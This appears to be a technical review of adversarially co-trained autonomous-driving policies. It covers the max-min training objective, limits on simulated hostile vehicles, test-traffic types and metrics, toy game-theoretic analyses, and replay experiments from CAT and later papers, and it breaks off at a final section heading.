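# Adversarially co-trained driving policies in ordinary human traffic

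## How driving policies are trained against adversarial traffic, and what transfer would mean

A driving policy is the part of an automated vehicle's software that turns what the vehicle observes into steering, throttle and braking. Many research groups train such policies by reinforcement learning. The policy drives in a simulator, gaining reward for progress and losing it for crashes, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make higher-reward behavior more likely. The simulated traffic often comes from recordings of real roads. In adversarial training, a second model, the adversary, controls one or more of the other vehicles and is rewarded when the vehicle under training, the ego vehicle, does badly. Researchers hope that a policy trained this way will also be safer in ordinary human traffic.

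Adversarial training is meant to make up for the shortage of dangerous events in recorded traffic. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes accident-prone events as extremely rare in such data and hard to collect. Optimizing for average reward makes the problem worse. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) points out that a policy can fail in the rare bad cases and still have a high expected reward. Suppose one scene in 10,000 contains a real hazard, and the penalty for a crash is 100 times the reward for a normal scene. A policy that crashes in every hazardous scene then loses about 1 percent of its average reward, so training provides only a weak signal to correct the failure.

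### The objective

Adversarial training replaces the average scene with the worst permitted one. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, with a discount factor that later work adds, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ J(\pi,f),\qquad J(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

At each time step $t$, the driving policy $\pi$ receives the state $s_t$ (the ego vehicle's speed and heading, its sensor readings, its route) and chooses an action $a_t$ (steering and acceleration). The rule $f$ determines how the traffic scene changes from one step to the next. It includes the hostile vehicle's behavior, so choosing $f$ amounts to choosing an adversary, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of adversaries that the designers permit. $R$ is the reward for one step, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, $T$ is the last step of the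 episode, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance in the driving and in the traffic. $J$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ against adversary $f$. The inner minimum selects the adversary that gives $\pi$ the lowest expected return, and the outer maximum selects the policy for which that lowest return is highest. When the adversary's reward is the negative of the ego vehicle's, the two play a zero-sum game.

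Zhang and colleagues define $R=d-\eta c$, where $d$ is the distance gained toward the destination, $c$ is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the collision penalty. $R$ has no term for the driver behind, who has to cope with the ego vehicle's braking. If training of this kind makes a policy more or less predictable to other people, that is a side effect.

Driving researchers adopted the idea in stages. Ma and colleagues trained a lane-keeping and lane-changing policy against an adversary that disturbed the ego vehicle's own steering and acceleration, on a road with no other vehicles. Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained hostile cars, but against a rule-based driver that did not learn.

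### One round of co-training

Solving the max-min problem directly is impractical, partly because nobody can differentiate through an ordinary traffic simulator. Researchers alternate between the two sides instead.

A recorded scene might show the ego vehicle approaching a junction while an oncoming car waits to turn left across its path. A forecasting model fitted to recorded human driving, known as a traffic prior, uses the opening moments to generate other possible futures for the oncoming car, each with a probability. The training program compares each candidate path with the ego vehicle's recent runs through the same scene to estimate the chance of a collision, then multiplies that chance by the path's probability. Waiting might have a probability of 0.6 and no collision risk, turning early a probability of 0.3 and a risk of 0.2, and swerving head-on into the ego vehicle's lane a probability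 of 0.001 and a risk of 0.9. The products are 0, 0.06 and 0.0009, so the oncoming car turns early because that path has the highest product. The simulator runs the scene with only that path changed, the current policy drives the ego vehicle, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy from the result.

The adversary then adapts to the updated policy. In CAT (closed-loop adversarial training), the method of Zhang and colleagues, the forecasting model stays fixed and only the store of recent ego runs is updated, so the choice of attack reflects the policy's latest behavior. In ADV-0, the framework of *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), the forecasting model's parameters also shift toward futures that hurt the current policy. Only ADV-0 is strictly adversarial co-training, in which two learners each update against the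 current version of the other. The literature calls both methods closed-loop. *Adv-BMT* (2025) contrasts this with open-loop training, in which the attacks target the recorded ego path and go into a fixed training set. Self-play differs from all of these because copies of one policy drive all the vehicles, and none is rewarded for another's failure.

### Why the adversary needs limits

An adversary that may do anything wins easily. Wachi observed that if several cars set out to ram the ego vehicle, it will surely fail, and the designer learns nothing useful from the failure. Wachi therefore gave each hostile car a personal reward that it loses by driving unnaturally. Later work mostly restricts the set $\mathcal{F}$, using the traffic prior, feasibility or solvability.

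The prior already restrains the adversary in the example above, where the head-on swerve lost because people almost never do it. The limit can also be explicit, as in ADV-0, which requires $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\text{prior}})\le\delta$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence on the left measures how far the adversary's distribution over futures departs from the human one, and $\delta$ is the largest departure allowed.

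Even when other vehicles behave plausibly, the ego vehicle may have no way to avoid a collision. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, give the example of a car that comes out of a blind spot and hits the ego vehicle from behind. Every action ends in the same penalty, so the learning algorithm cannot tell which was better, and they argue that a policy trained on such scenes becomes excessively cautious. They therefore require each scene $\phi$ to be solvable, which means that $\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\phi)\ge\delta_{\text{safe}}$, or that at least one possible policy gets through it safely. Since nobody can search all policies, they let a rule-based expert drive the scene and accept it if the expert avoids a collision and covers enough of the route. The expert knows the other vehicle's path in advance, so a scene may pass this check even if no driver without that knowledge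 could have avoided a collision. A scene may also fail only because this expert drove it badly.

Feasibility applies the same idea moment by moment. *FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) defines a function $h$ that is positive when the ego vehicle breaks a safety constraint, here by coming too close to another vehicle. For each state, the method estimates the lowest peak value of $h$ that any way of driving could achieve from there on. States where that value is zero or less form the largest feasible region, from which the ego vehicle can still avoid breaking the constraint. The hostile car attacks while the ego vehicle is inside this region. Once the ego vehicle leaves it, the training objective changes to favor bringing the ego vehicle back to safety. The ideal attack therefore pushes the ego vehicle close to the region's boundary but not across it.

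Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, that overly conservative validity constraints can also keep genuine edge cases from turning up. A prior fitted to everyday recordings, for instance, gives very little weight to drunk drivers.

### Three kinds of test traffic

In log replay, every vehicle except the ego vehicle repeats its recorded path and does not react. The recorded motion is human, but it took place around a different driver. *SimNet* (2021) shows that when a planner drives slightly slower than the car in the recording, the car behind keeps to its path and runs into it. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) likewise finds many collisions under replay once the ego vehicle departs from the log, and substantially fewer when learned reactive models control the traffic. Replay can also hide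 hesitation. One planner in the SimNet tests had learned to wait for the car behind to creep forward before it pulled away. The car behind always did this under replay, but in reactive traffic it did not, and the ego vehicle stayed at the intersection.

Both errors matter for adversarially trained policies. If such a policy has become more cautious, log replay may produce rear-end crashes that a real following driver would have avoided, and fail to measure the delay the policy causes.

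Reactive traffic adjusts to the ego vehicle. It usually follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its desired speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead. The nuPlan benchmark, which Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) present in *Towards learning-based planning*, offers both IDM traffic and replayed recordings. Its IDM cars follow the center line of their lane, while pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) note in *nuPlan-R* that IDM cars respond only to the vehicle in front and so react late in complex traffic. With the same planner, the ego vehicle's collision rate was 2.33 percent in IDM traffic and 1.45 percent in traffic from their learned model.

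Traffic models that imitate recordings face unfamiliar situations when the ego vehicle does something the recorded driver did not, and *ReactSim-Bench* reports that their collision counts then rise markedly. The more unusually a policy drives, the less we can trust the simulated traffic around it to respond as people would. This is a problem when unusual driving is part of what is being tested.

Live tests put people at the wheel of the other vehicles, in a driving simulator, on a closed track or on public roads. These tests are slow and small in scale, and nobody may stage dangerous situations on a real road. However, they do capture how drivers adapt to an automated vehicle's behavior. Rahmani and colleagues explain that the same driver may follow an automated vehicle closely after seeing it drive smoothly, but stay far back after seeing it stop abruptly once.

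### What the tests count

Crash rate is the share of test episodes in which the ego vehicle hits another road user, and route completion is the share of the planned route that it covers. Both describe a policy's nominal performance when measured in ordinary traffic with no adversary present. Where a collision ends the episode, avoiding crashes also raises route completion, so a policy can become slower without its route completion changing.

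Some studies count only at-fault collisions. Under the nuPlan rule, the ego vehicle is at fault when it hits a stopped road user, something in front of it, or a vehicle in the next lane while changing lanes. It is not at fault when it is hit from behind or is standing still. This excludes the false rear-end crashes that log replay produces. It also excludes rear-end crashes that happen because the ego vehicle brakes for no reason in front of a human driver, which is one of the harms that critics of worst-case training would expect.

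nuPlan measures progress by dividing the distance the ego vehicle travels along the route by the distance the recorded human travelled. It measures comfort by comparing acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and steering rate with human values. Time to collision is the time until two road users would meet if both kept their present speed and heading. nuPlan combines these with speed-limit compliance in a weighted average, and an at-fault crash with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian sets the whole score for the scene to zero. Progress carries 5 of the 16 weight points, so a policy that covers 70 percent of the human's distance and does everything else perfectly scores about 0.91. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics reward conservative driving, and a reader could easily miss the drawbacks of adversarial training in a composite score of this kind.

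Interaction metrics come closer to measuring what other drivers experience. The survey by Rahmani and colleagues lists how often a vehicle accepts a gap when merging, whether it yields at unprotected turns, and how many seconds it stays behind the car ahead. It also lists post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a patch of road and the next one entering it.

### Four claims about transfer

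The statement that a policy "drives better among ordinary people" contains several claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others. Each claim compares the policy with a similar one trained without an adversary.

- In ordinary traffic, the adversarially trained policy crashes less.
- In rare dangerous situations that people really produced, it crashes less. Success against the adversary it trained with does not establish this.
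- It loses no progress and no comfort: it arrives as soon and rides as smoothly.
- Other drivers can predict it and live with it. This includes keeping to conventions, workable ways to coordinate (who yields, how much gap to leave) that function because others expect them.

A policy that creeps through every junction could satisfy both claims about crashes and fail the rest. The claims also need different tests. Crashes are rare in ordinary traffic, so counting them takes many episodes, which simulation can easily supply. Testing predictability requires people to predict what the policy will do, so simulated traffic can at best provide weak evidence of it.

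The optimistic view is that hostile scenes are concentrated versions of ordinary ones. A driver who has learned to cover the brake when a car edges out of a side street can use that skill every day. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that when the policy and the attacks evolve together, the policy has to acquire general skills because there is no fixed set of scenes to overfit. If the traffic prior works, the adversary behaves like a careless human driver, which is common on real roads.

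The pessimistic expectation is that the policy will transfer poorly, because it prepares for a driver who is trying to hit it and almost nobody on the road is. Ma and colleagues reasoned that a controller built on the worst case will be overly cautious, and a strictly zero-sum adversary may become so predictably aggressive that the policy learns little beyond how to beat that one opponent. The policy could also handle driving conventions badly. If a human driver slows down to let the ego vehicle merge, a policy trained among cars that close gaps on purpose may decline the offer or brake, and the drivers behind then have to react.

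Neither expectation has to hold for all four claims, and much depends on how tightly $\mathcal{F}$ limits the adversary. A tightly limited adversary behaves much like ordinary traffic, so training against it should do little harm and perhaps little good. Looser limits increase both the possible gain in emergencies and the possible damage to everyday driving.

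## What theory predicts about worst-case training and everyday traffic

### Caution: whether to take a gap

Suppose the ego vehicle wants to cross in front of another car. The other driver may yield, or may attack by speeding up to close the gap. Going pays 10 if the driver yields and −100 if the driver attacks. Waiting always pays 4. If the driver attacks with probability $p$, going pays on average

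$$10(1-p)-100p=10-110p$$

This is more than 4 as long as $p$ is below 6/110, or about 5.5 percent.

If real drivers attack once in a thousand encounters, going earns 9.89 on average and waiting earns 4. An adversary without limits attacks every time, and a policy that goes with probability $q$ earns $4-104q$ against it. The guaranteed payoff is highest at $q=0$, so training against this adversary produces a policy that always waits. In ordinary traffic, that policy earns about 5.9 points less per encounter than one that always goes.

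If the adversary is capped at 5 percent, going earns 4.5 against it, so training produces a policy that goes. Training on ordinary traffic would have produced the same policy, so the adversary brings no benefit and the policy loses nothing in ordinary traffic. With a cap of 6 percent, going earns only 3.4, so the policy waits and loses the whole 5.9 points. A real policy can also slow down or edge forward, so its losses would probably grow more gradually. Still, the designer rarely knows the threshold at which the policy starts to wait, and it depends on the collision penalty. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 lowers the threshold to 0.6 percent.

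This analysis assumes that the ego vehicle must commit before it knows whether the other driver will yield or attack. A policy that could always tell would go when the other driver was a yielder and wait when it was an attacker. It would earn 9.99 in ordinary traffic and 4 against constant attack, at least as much as either simple policy in both settings, so the trade-off would disappear.

Real cues are less reliable. Suppose the ego vehicle detects early acceleration in 95 percent of attackers but also falsely detects it in 2 percent of yielders. A policy that waits only when it detects this cue earns 9.87 in ordinary traffic, just 0.02 less than always going. If half the drivers in training attack, this policy earns 4.34, against 4 for always waiting and −45 for always going, so training would favor it. If every driver attacks, it earns −1.2 and always waiting is better again, so an imperfect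 cue helps only when the adversary is limited.

The adversary may also learn to hide the cue by behaving like a yielding driver until the last moment. A traffic prior, which keeps attacks plausible by favoring those that resemble ordinary driving, offers little protection against this and may make the attacks hard to recognize.

### Conventions: which side to keep to

Two cars meet on a narrow road with no markings. Each driver keeps to their own right or their own left. Both cars score 1 if the drivers choose the same side and 0 otherwise. If the ego vehicle keeps right with probability $q$, an adversary that knows the policy picks whichever side makes a match less likely, so the ego vehicle scores the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$ on average. It can guarantee an average of at most 0.5, which it does by choosing each side with equal probability. Among people who always keep right, this random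 policy still averages 0.5, while always keeping right scores 1.

Worst-case training pushes a driving policy toward randomness because an adversary can exploit any fixed habit, including the habits that make ordinary traffic work. Other drivers cannot adapt to a car that chooses its side at random, though they can learn to expect one that waits at every gap.

A strong convention survives a fairly loose cap, though. If the adversary may break the convention in at most a share $c$ of encounters, keeping right earns at least $1-c$, which is more than 0.5 until $c$ reaches one half. The two games can be compared using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which ADV-0 uses to limit its adversary. If one driver in a thousand misbehaves in ordinary traffic, raising the attack rate at the gap to the 5.5 percent threshold takes a divergence of about 0.17, while breaking the keep-right convention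 half the time takes about 2.8. An adversary with a limit between those values would make the policy timid at gaps without changing which side it chooses.

Weaker habits are easier to disrupt. If only 60 percent of drivers follow a habit, a divergence of 0.02 is enough to make it useless as a guide, although following it was worth only 0.6 before the change. Much of everyday driving, such as who goes first when two lanes merge, is probably closer to this weak habit than to the habit of keeping right.

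### What convergence guarantees

Instead of a fixed cap, the theory in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* charges the adversary a price for departing from human driving. The adversary minimizes the ego vehicle's return plus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the traffic prior. Its best response to a policy $\pi$ is

$$P^*(Y)\ \propto\ P_{\text{prior}}(Y)\,e^{-J(\pi,Y)/\tau}$$

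where $Y$ is a possible future path for the hostile car and $J(\pi,Y)$ is the ego vehicle's return when the car takes that path. A path becomes more likely the more it hurts the ego vehicle. When the temperature $\tau$ is high, the adversary stays close to recorded driving, and as $\tau$ approaches zero it picks the most harmful path that the prior allows at all.

Theorem 3.1 states that alternating updates of the policy and the adversary converge to a unique Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. The proof analyzes one round of updating the estimated value of every traffic state, with the ego vehicle choosing its best action and the adversary its best response. Each round multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of estimates by at most the discount factor $\gamma$, so repeated rounds converge to a single set of estimates.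 At the paper's $\gamma$ of 0.99, halving the remaining error takes up to 69 rounds.

This holds for exact updates in an idealized game. The actual program scores 32 candidate paths per scene with a geometric shortcut and leaves the divergence term out of the ego vehicle's reward. The paper's appendix acknowledges these differences.

Even exact convergence would not determine how the equilibrium policy drives in ordinary traffic. The gap game can be solved under the same rules, with a prior attack rate of one in a thousand. If the policy goes with probability $q$, the adversary's odds of attacking are $(0.001/0.999)\,e^{110q/\tau}$. A policy that sometimes goes and sometimes waits can be in equilibrium only if both actions have the same expected value, which requires an attack rate of exactly 6/110. Solving for $q$ gives about $0.037\tau$, up to a maximum of 1.

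At a temperature of 20, the equilibrium policy goes 74 percent of the time and loses about 1.5 points per encounter in ordinary traffic. At 5, it goes 18 percent of the time and loses 4.8 points. Above 27, it always goes and loses nothing. Each of these policies is the unique equilibrium for its temperature.

ADV-0 chooses among its candidate paths at a temperature of 0.1, with typical returns between 40 and 50. Lowering a path's estimated return by one point makes it about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen, so ADV-0 nearly always picks the candidate with the lowest estimated return. Most of the restraint must therefore come from which paths become candidates. If the 32 candidates were independent draws from human driving, a one-in-a-thousand attack would appear in about 3 percent of scenes, which is below the threshold in the gap game. The real share should be higher because training shifts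 the generator toward harmful paths.

### The transfer bound

Theorem 3.2 addresses transfer to real traffic directly:

$$J(\pi,P_{\text{real}})\ \ge\ J(\pi,P_{\text{adv}})-\frac{\gamma V_{\max}\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,G_{\text{ref}})\right]}$$

The left side is the policy's expected return in real traffic. The first term on the right is its return against the adversary it trained with, and the rest penalizes the difference between real and adversarial traffic. $G_{\text{ref}}$ is the traffic prior, and $G_{\text{adv}}$ is the same model after the adversarial updates. The expectation averages their divergence over scenes. $V_{\max}$ is the largest discounted return possible from any state.

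The proof splits the difference in return between two kinds of traffic into a sum over time steps. Each step contributes the difference in the next state's expected value under the two traffic models. That difference is at most $2V_{\max}$ times the total variation distance between the models, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. Adding up the discounted steps produces the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence.

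The sum compares the adversary's traffic with real traffic, but the divergence in the theorem compares the adversary with $G_{\text{ref}}$. Appendix B connects the two only by assuming that traffic generated by $G_{\text{ref}}$ closely approximates real traffic, since the model learned from a large set of recordings. Without that assumption, the penalty needs a second term, $2\gamma V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the total variation distance between real traffic and $G_{\text{ref}}$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $V_{\max}=50$, a distance of 1 percent adds 99 points to the penalty, about twice the return of a typical episode.

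The appendix makes a related assumption that real traffic stays within a region around the prior. It describes this assumption as strong and limits the guarantee to events that are plausible under the pretrained model. Everyday driving poses a further problem because ADV-0 fixes the hostile car's path at the start of each scene, whereas a real driver responds when the ego vehicle hesitates or brakes. Treating a fixed path as equivalent to a real driver leaves out the reactions that matter most to whether other people can tolerate the policy.

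The penalty is also too large. With $\gamma=0.99$, $V_{\max}=50$ and a KL divergence of 0.1, it is about 2,200 points, while returns are near 50. A car that crashed immediately in every scene would score about −10 and still satisfy the inequality. The divergence would have to be around 0.0000005 for the penalty to fall to 5 points. In the gap game, a divergence that small would let the adversary raise the attack rate only from 0.1 percent to about 0.103 percent.

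These figures understate the theorem's penalty. The paper defines $V_{\max}$ as the largest one-step reward divided by $1-\gamma$. The bonus for reaching the destination is 10, so $V_{\max}$ is at least 1,000 and the penalty is at least 44,000. The paper also reports a KL drift of 0.27 after 2 million training steps. If that is the divergence in the theorem, the penalty is about 3,600 even with $V_{\max}$ at 50.

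A more direct argument gives a much smaller bound. Since ADV-0 draws the hostile car's whole path once per scene, the expected return is an average over paths. Changing the path probabilities can shift that average by at most the range of possible returns times the total variation distance. If returns lie between 0 and 50 and the KL divergence is 0.1, the shift is at most about 11 points. A bound this small would be informative, but it still depends on real traffic matching the model.

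The first version of the paper called Theorem 3.2 a "certified" lower bound on real-world return. The current version no longer uses that word for the theorem and describes the training procedure as a tractable surrogate for improving the bound. It still titles a companion theorem about accumulated safety cost "safety certificate". The penalty in that theorem has $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator. With a maximum cost of 1 per step and a divergence of 0.1, the theorem allows an extra cost of about 4,400, although the discounted total can never exceed 100.

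Theorem 3.2 compares one policy's performance in two kinds of traffic, so even a tight version would not show how much adversarial training worsens everyday driving. Measuring that requires comparing two policies in the same traffic. For example, the policy that always waits at the gap scores 4 both against the adversary and in ordinary traffic, so its performance transfers perfectly, but in ordinary traffic it still scores 5.9 points less than the policy that goes.

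### The older trade-off between robustness and accuracy

The expectation that robustness has a price comes largely from image classification, where the attacks are of another kind. An attacker changes each pixel slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, until the network gives a wrong answer. Adversarial training then minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\mu\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\mu),\,y_i\big)$$

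Here $x_i$ is one of $n$ training images, $y_i$ its correct label, $\mu$ the attacker's change, $\varepsilon$ the largest change allowed, and $\mathcal{L}$ the error of the network $f_\theta$. The label stays the same however the attacker alters the image, so the network has to give the same answer for every allowed change to $x_i$.

Results about altered inputs do not automatically apply to hostile drivers, because a hostile driver changes the scene itself. The sensors detect that change accurately, and the correct action changes too. A driving policy that can tell two drivers apart can proceed with one and wait for the other.

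*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that the trade-off can be unavoidable in a simple setting. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give a version with numbers. The task is to predict a label, +1 or −1, from one strong feature that equals the label 90 percent of the time and $d$ weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of $10/\sqrt{d}$ times the label. With 10,000 weak features, that mean is only 0.1 times the label, so a single weak feature is almost no help in predicting the label, but the average of all of them identifies it almost perfectly.

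Shifting every weak feature by 0.2 against the label gives their mean the wrong sign almost every time, but it cannot change the sign of the strong feature. A classifier that must withstand this attack therefore has to rely on the strong feature, and its accuracy on normal data is 90 percent instead of nearly 100.

Something similar could happen in traffic. People often use several faint signs, such as a slight loss of speed or a little extra room, to tell that a driver will yield. If an adversary learns to fake those signs, the policy may stop using them and wait until the other car has clearly stopped. It would then lose the ability to recognize early that a driver will yield, which lets it escape the trade-off in the gap game.

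*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) disputes how general the trade-off is. It attributes the trade-off to shortcuts, which are correlations that hold in the training environment but break elsewhere, and proposes relying on causes that stay predictive when conditions change. This may help a policy that has learned a coincidental pattern in its recordings. It does not remove the trade-off in the gap game, where the policy uses no shortcut but lacks information. Conventions are also difficult for the proposal. "Keep right" applies only in some countries, but a driver who ignored it for that reason would be dangerous everywhere.

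*Implementing Responsible AI* (2023), a review, reports that training a model to resist attacks may raise accuracy when the training set is small and tends to lower it when the set is large. ADV-0 trains on a small set of 400 recorded scenes, so adversarial paths could improve ordinary driving just by adding variety. A comparison with plain replay cannot show whether an improvement came from that variety or from the paths being adversarial.

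The strongest warning from robotics came from Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*. They built a wheeled robot that follows a person at about one meter, steering from laser range scans. A network with standard training completed all seven test scenarios, but an artificial scan could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimeters ahead. They then trained networks that provably never drive forward when the scan falls into a defined set of danger readings. As they widened the set in three stages, the number of completed scenarios fell to five, then four, then zero.

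This experiment is closer to adversarial traffic than pixel attacks are, because the danger readings represent obstacles that call for a different action. The two milder versions failed only while moving forward, near the edge of the danger set, on tasks such as passing through a narrow hallway. By analogy, a driving policy's performance might drop most in harmless situations that resemble attacks, such as tight merges, and an average over all traffic could hide the drop. The analogy is loose, because the robot imitated demonstrations and had to satisfy a proof that covered every scan in the set, including scans that no real room would produce. The evidence also comes from only seven scenarios.

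The same group revisited the question with 456 models in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022). One task was to steer a simulated car from camera images, and leaving the road counted as a crash. Most networks with standard training completed all 200 runs in the summer and winter conditions they had trained on. No network trained against large pixel changes drove safely, and adversarial training made driving worse in unfamiliar autumn and night scenes. Larger networks and vision transformers, a newer network design, performed better. The researchers concluded that the loss of ordinary performance still outweighed the gains by an order of magnitude.

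In one of their results, however, adversarial training improved accuracy on new images. On a task of recognizing hand gestures, the largest vision transformer, trained with a more advanced adversarial method, reached 88.9 percent accuracy on new images and 89.7 percent under attack, compared with 85.9 and 20.8 percent with standard training. The best network of any size with standard training was still more accurate on new images, at 94.1 percent, but it got less than 1 percent right under attack.

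## Experiments on replayed ordinary traffic

Researchers can test whether adversarial training harms everyday driving by training one policy with an adversary and one without, then running both through recordings of ordinary traffic not used in training. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison when they introduced CAT in 2023, and several later studies follow their design.

### The CAT experiment

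The experiment used 500 scenes with complex interactions from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD), a public collection of nine-second traffic recordings. The researchers trained on 400 scenes and kept 100 for testing.

CAT changes the path of one opponent in each scene, a vehicle that WOMD marks as relevant to the ego vehicle. The first second stays as recorded. For the other eight, CAT picks the highest-scoring of 32 paths that its forecasting model proposes. The score of path $i$ is

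$$S_i=P_i\sum_{j=1}^{5}Q_j\,C_{ij}$$

Here $P_i$ is the forecasting model's probability for the path. The sum runs over the ego vehicle's five most recent runs through the scene, and $Q_j$ is the probability of run $j$ under the driving policy. $C_{ij}$ is 0 if the two vehicles never touch and $0.99^k$ if they first touch at time step $k$. At ten steps per second, a collision after one second counts for 0.90 and one after eight seconds for 0.45, which accounts for the forecast's growing uncertainty.

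Zhang and colleagues used TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train policies in each of four kinds of traffic. The policies performed as follows on the 100 unmodified test recordings.

| Training traffic | Crash rate | Route completion |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 19.9% | 72.9% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 62.4% |
| Attacks fixed before training | 17.2% | 68.9% |
| Adaptive attacks (CAT) | 13.4% | 72.5% |

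The first and last rows show the effect of the whole procedure. CAT reduced crashes by about a third and left route completion almost unchanged. The gain was larger against fresh CAT attacks, where the crash rate fell from 43.3 to 28.2 percent.

Comparing fixed and adaptive attacks isolates the effect of aiming at the policy's own recent driving instead of the recorded human path. Adaptation lowered the crash rate by another 3.7 points and reversed the 4-point drop in route completion that the fixed attacks had caused.

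The rule-based attacks use no traffic prior. They move the opponent along a smooth curve into the ego vehicle's path, whether or not a person would drive that way. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these attacks made the policy over-conservative. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the prior, because the rule also produces different attacks and succeeds at a different rate.

A policy that covers less road has fewer chances to crash. Dividing the crash rate by route completion gives about 0.27 crashes per full route with training on recordings only, 0.25 with either rule-based or fixed attacks, and 0.19 with CAT. Most of the apparent benefit of the rule-based attacks disappears after this adjustment, while most of CAT's remains.

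CAT avoided 6.5 crashes per 100 scenes, but its route completion fell by 0.4 points. If a crash ends the run halfway along the route on average, avoiding those crashes should have raised completion by about 3 points. The policy therefore probably lost some distance in other ways, such as driving more slowly or leaving the road. This evidence is weak, because the reported spread in completion is about 2 points.

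### Four runs of the same comparison

Three later papers trained their own CAT policies with TD3 and compared them with policies trained only on recordings. Their log-replay results can be compared with the original ones.

| Source | Crash rate, recordings only | Crash rate, CAT | Change in route completion with CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 19.9% | 13.4% | −0.4 points |
| *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* | 23% | 18% | Lower |
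| *Adv-BMT* | 14% | 10% | +2 points |
| *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* | 21.0% | 16.0% | +2.8 points |

The crash rate fell by between a fifth and a third in all four results. This agreement is the best evidence in the group that adaptive attacks can reduce crashes on ordinary recordings, but the results are not fully independent. The second paper started from the same 500 scenes and kept 370 of them, and the fourth follows the same protocol. *Adv-BMT* drew its own 500 training scenes at random and tested on 100 scenes from WOMD's validation set, but it shares two authors with CAT.

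Recent papers still use this design. *RCG* (2025) used 400 training scenes and 100 ordinary test scenes, and added 100 harder test scenes. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used the same 400/100 split and also measured average speed.

CAT looks weakest on speed. In the log-replay test of *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, the CAT-trained policy crashed less than the policy trained only on recordings, but it also drove more slowly and covered less of the route. Under attack, its average speed was 22 percent lower, and its route completion was 58 percent, compared with 62 percent for the other policy. Critics of worst-case training would predict this pattern.

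The same paper offers a possible remedy, its own method SAGE, which trains two versions of the forecasting model, one that favors dangerous paths and one that favors realistic ones, and blends their parameters to set how aggressive the opponent is. Training starts with mild, infrequent attacks, then makes them stronger and more frequent. This is meant to keep the policy from forgetting normal driving while it learns to survive attacks. According to the paper, the SAGE-trained policy had the best overall log-replay performance. Under attack, it drove about 2 percent faster than the policy trained only on recordings, covered more of the route (69 percent against 62) and had lower jerk. The slowdown with CAT may therefore come from the kind of attack and its timing. However, SAGE's own developers made the comparison. SAGE also differs from CAT in both respects, so the schedule may not explain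 the improvement.

### When fixed attacks do not help

*Adv-BMT* reports the clearest case of adversarial training making no difference to ordinary driving. It generated one attack for each of 500 recordings and trained policies on an even mix of recordings and attacks. The policy trained with fixed CAT attacks crashed in 14 percent of the unmodified test scenes, the same as the policy trained only on recordings. Route completion was 71 percent with the attacks and 72 percent without them.

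Other fixed attacks did somewhat better. The crash rate was 13 percent with STRIVE and 12 percent with SEAL, two earlier attack generators, and 11 percent with the paper's own method. That method inserts an extra car instead of changing an existing one. It sets the collision first, including its time and angle, and a model then predicts the car's movements backward from the impact. A filter removes paths in which the car turns implausibly or mostly waits for the ego vehicle to arrive. Setting the collision in advance produces more varied attacks on the same recording, which may explain the better result.

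Policies trained against adaptive attacks again had the lowest crash rates, 10 percent with CAT and 9 percent with Adv-BMT. Both completed 74 percent of the route. As in the original experiment, making CAT adaptive improved the result by about 4 points.

Each run lasted one million simulation steps, so a policy trained on the even mix spent about half as much time in ordinary traffic as the policy trained on recordings alone. None of the mixed training sets produced a higher crash rate in ordinary scenes. If hostile traffic seriously disrupted normal driving skills, this experiment should have had a good chance of showing it.

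Adaptive CAT crashed in a smaller share of runs than recordings only, but its summed safety cost per episode was higher, at 2.02 compared with 1.41. The summed cost can include violations other than collisions with vehicles, and repeated violations within one run, which the share of runs with a crash can miss. Adaptive Adv-BMT had a cost of 1.25, with a spread across seeds of 0.52, so its improvement over recordings only is uncertain.

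### An adversary that targets the whole return

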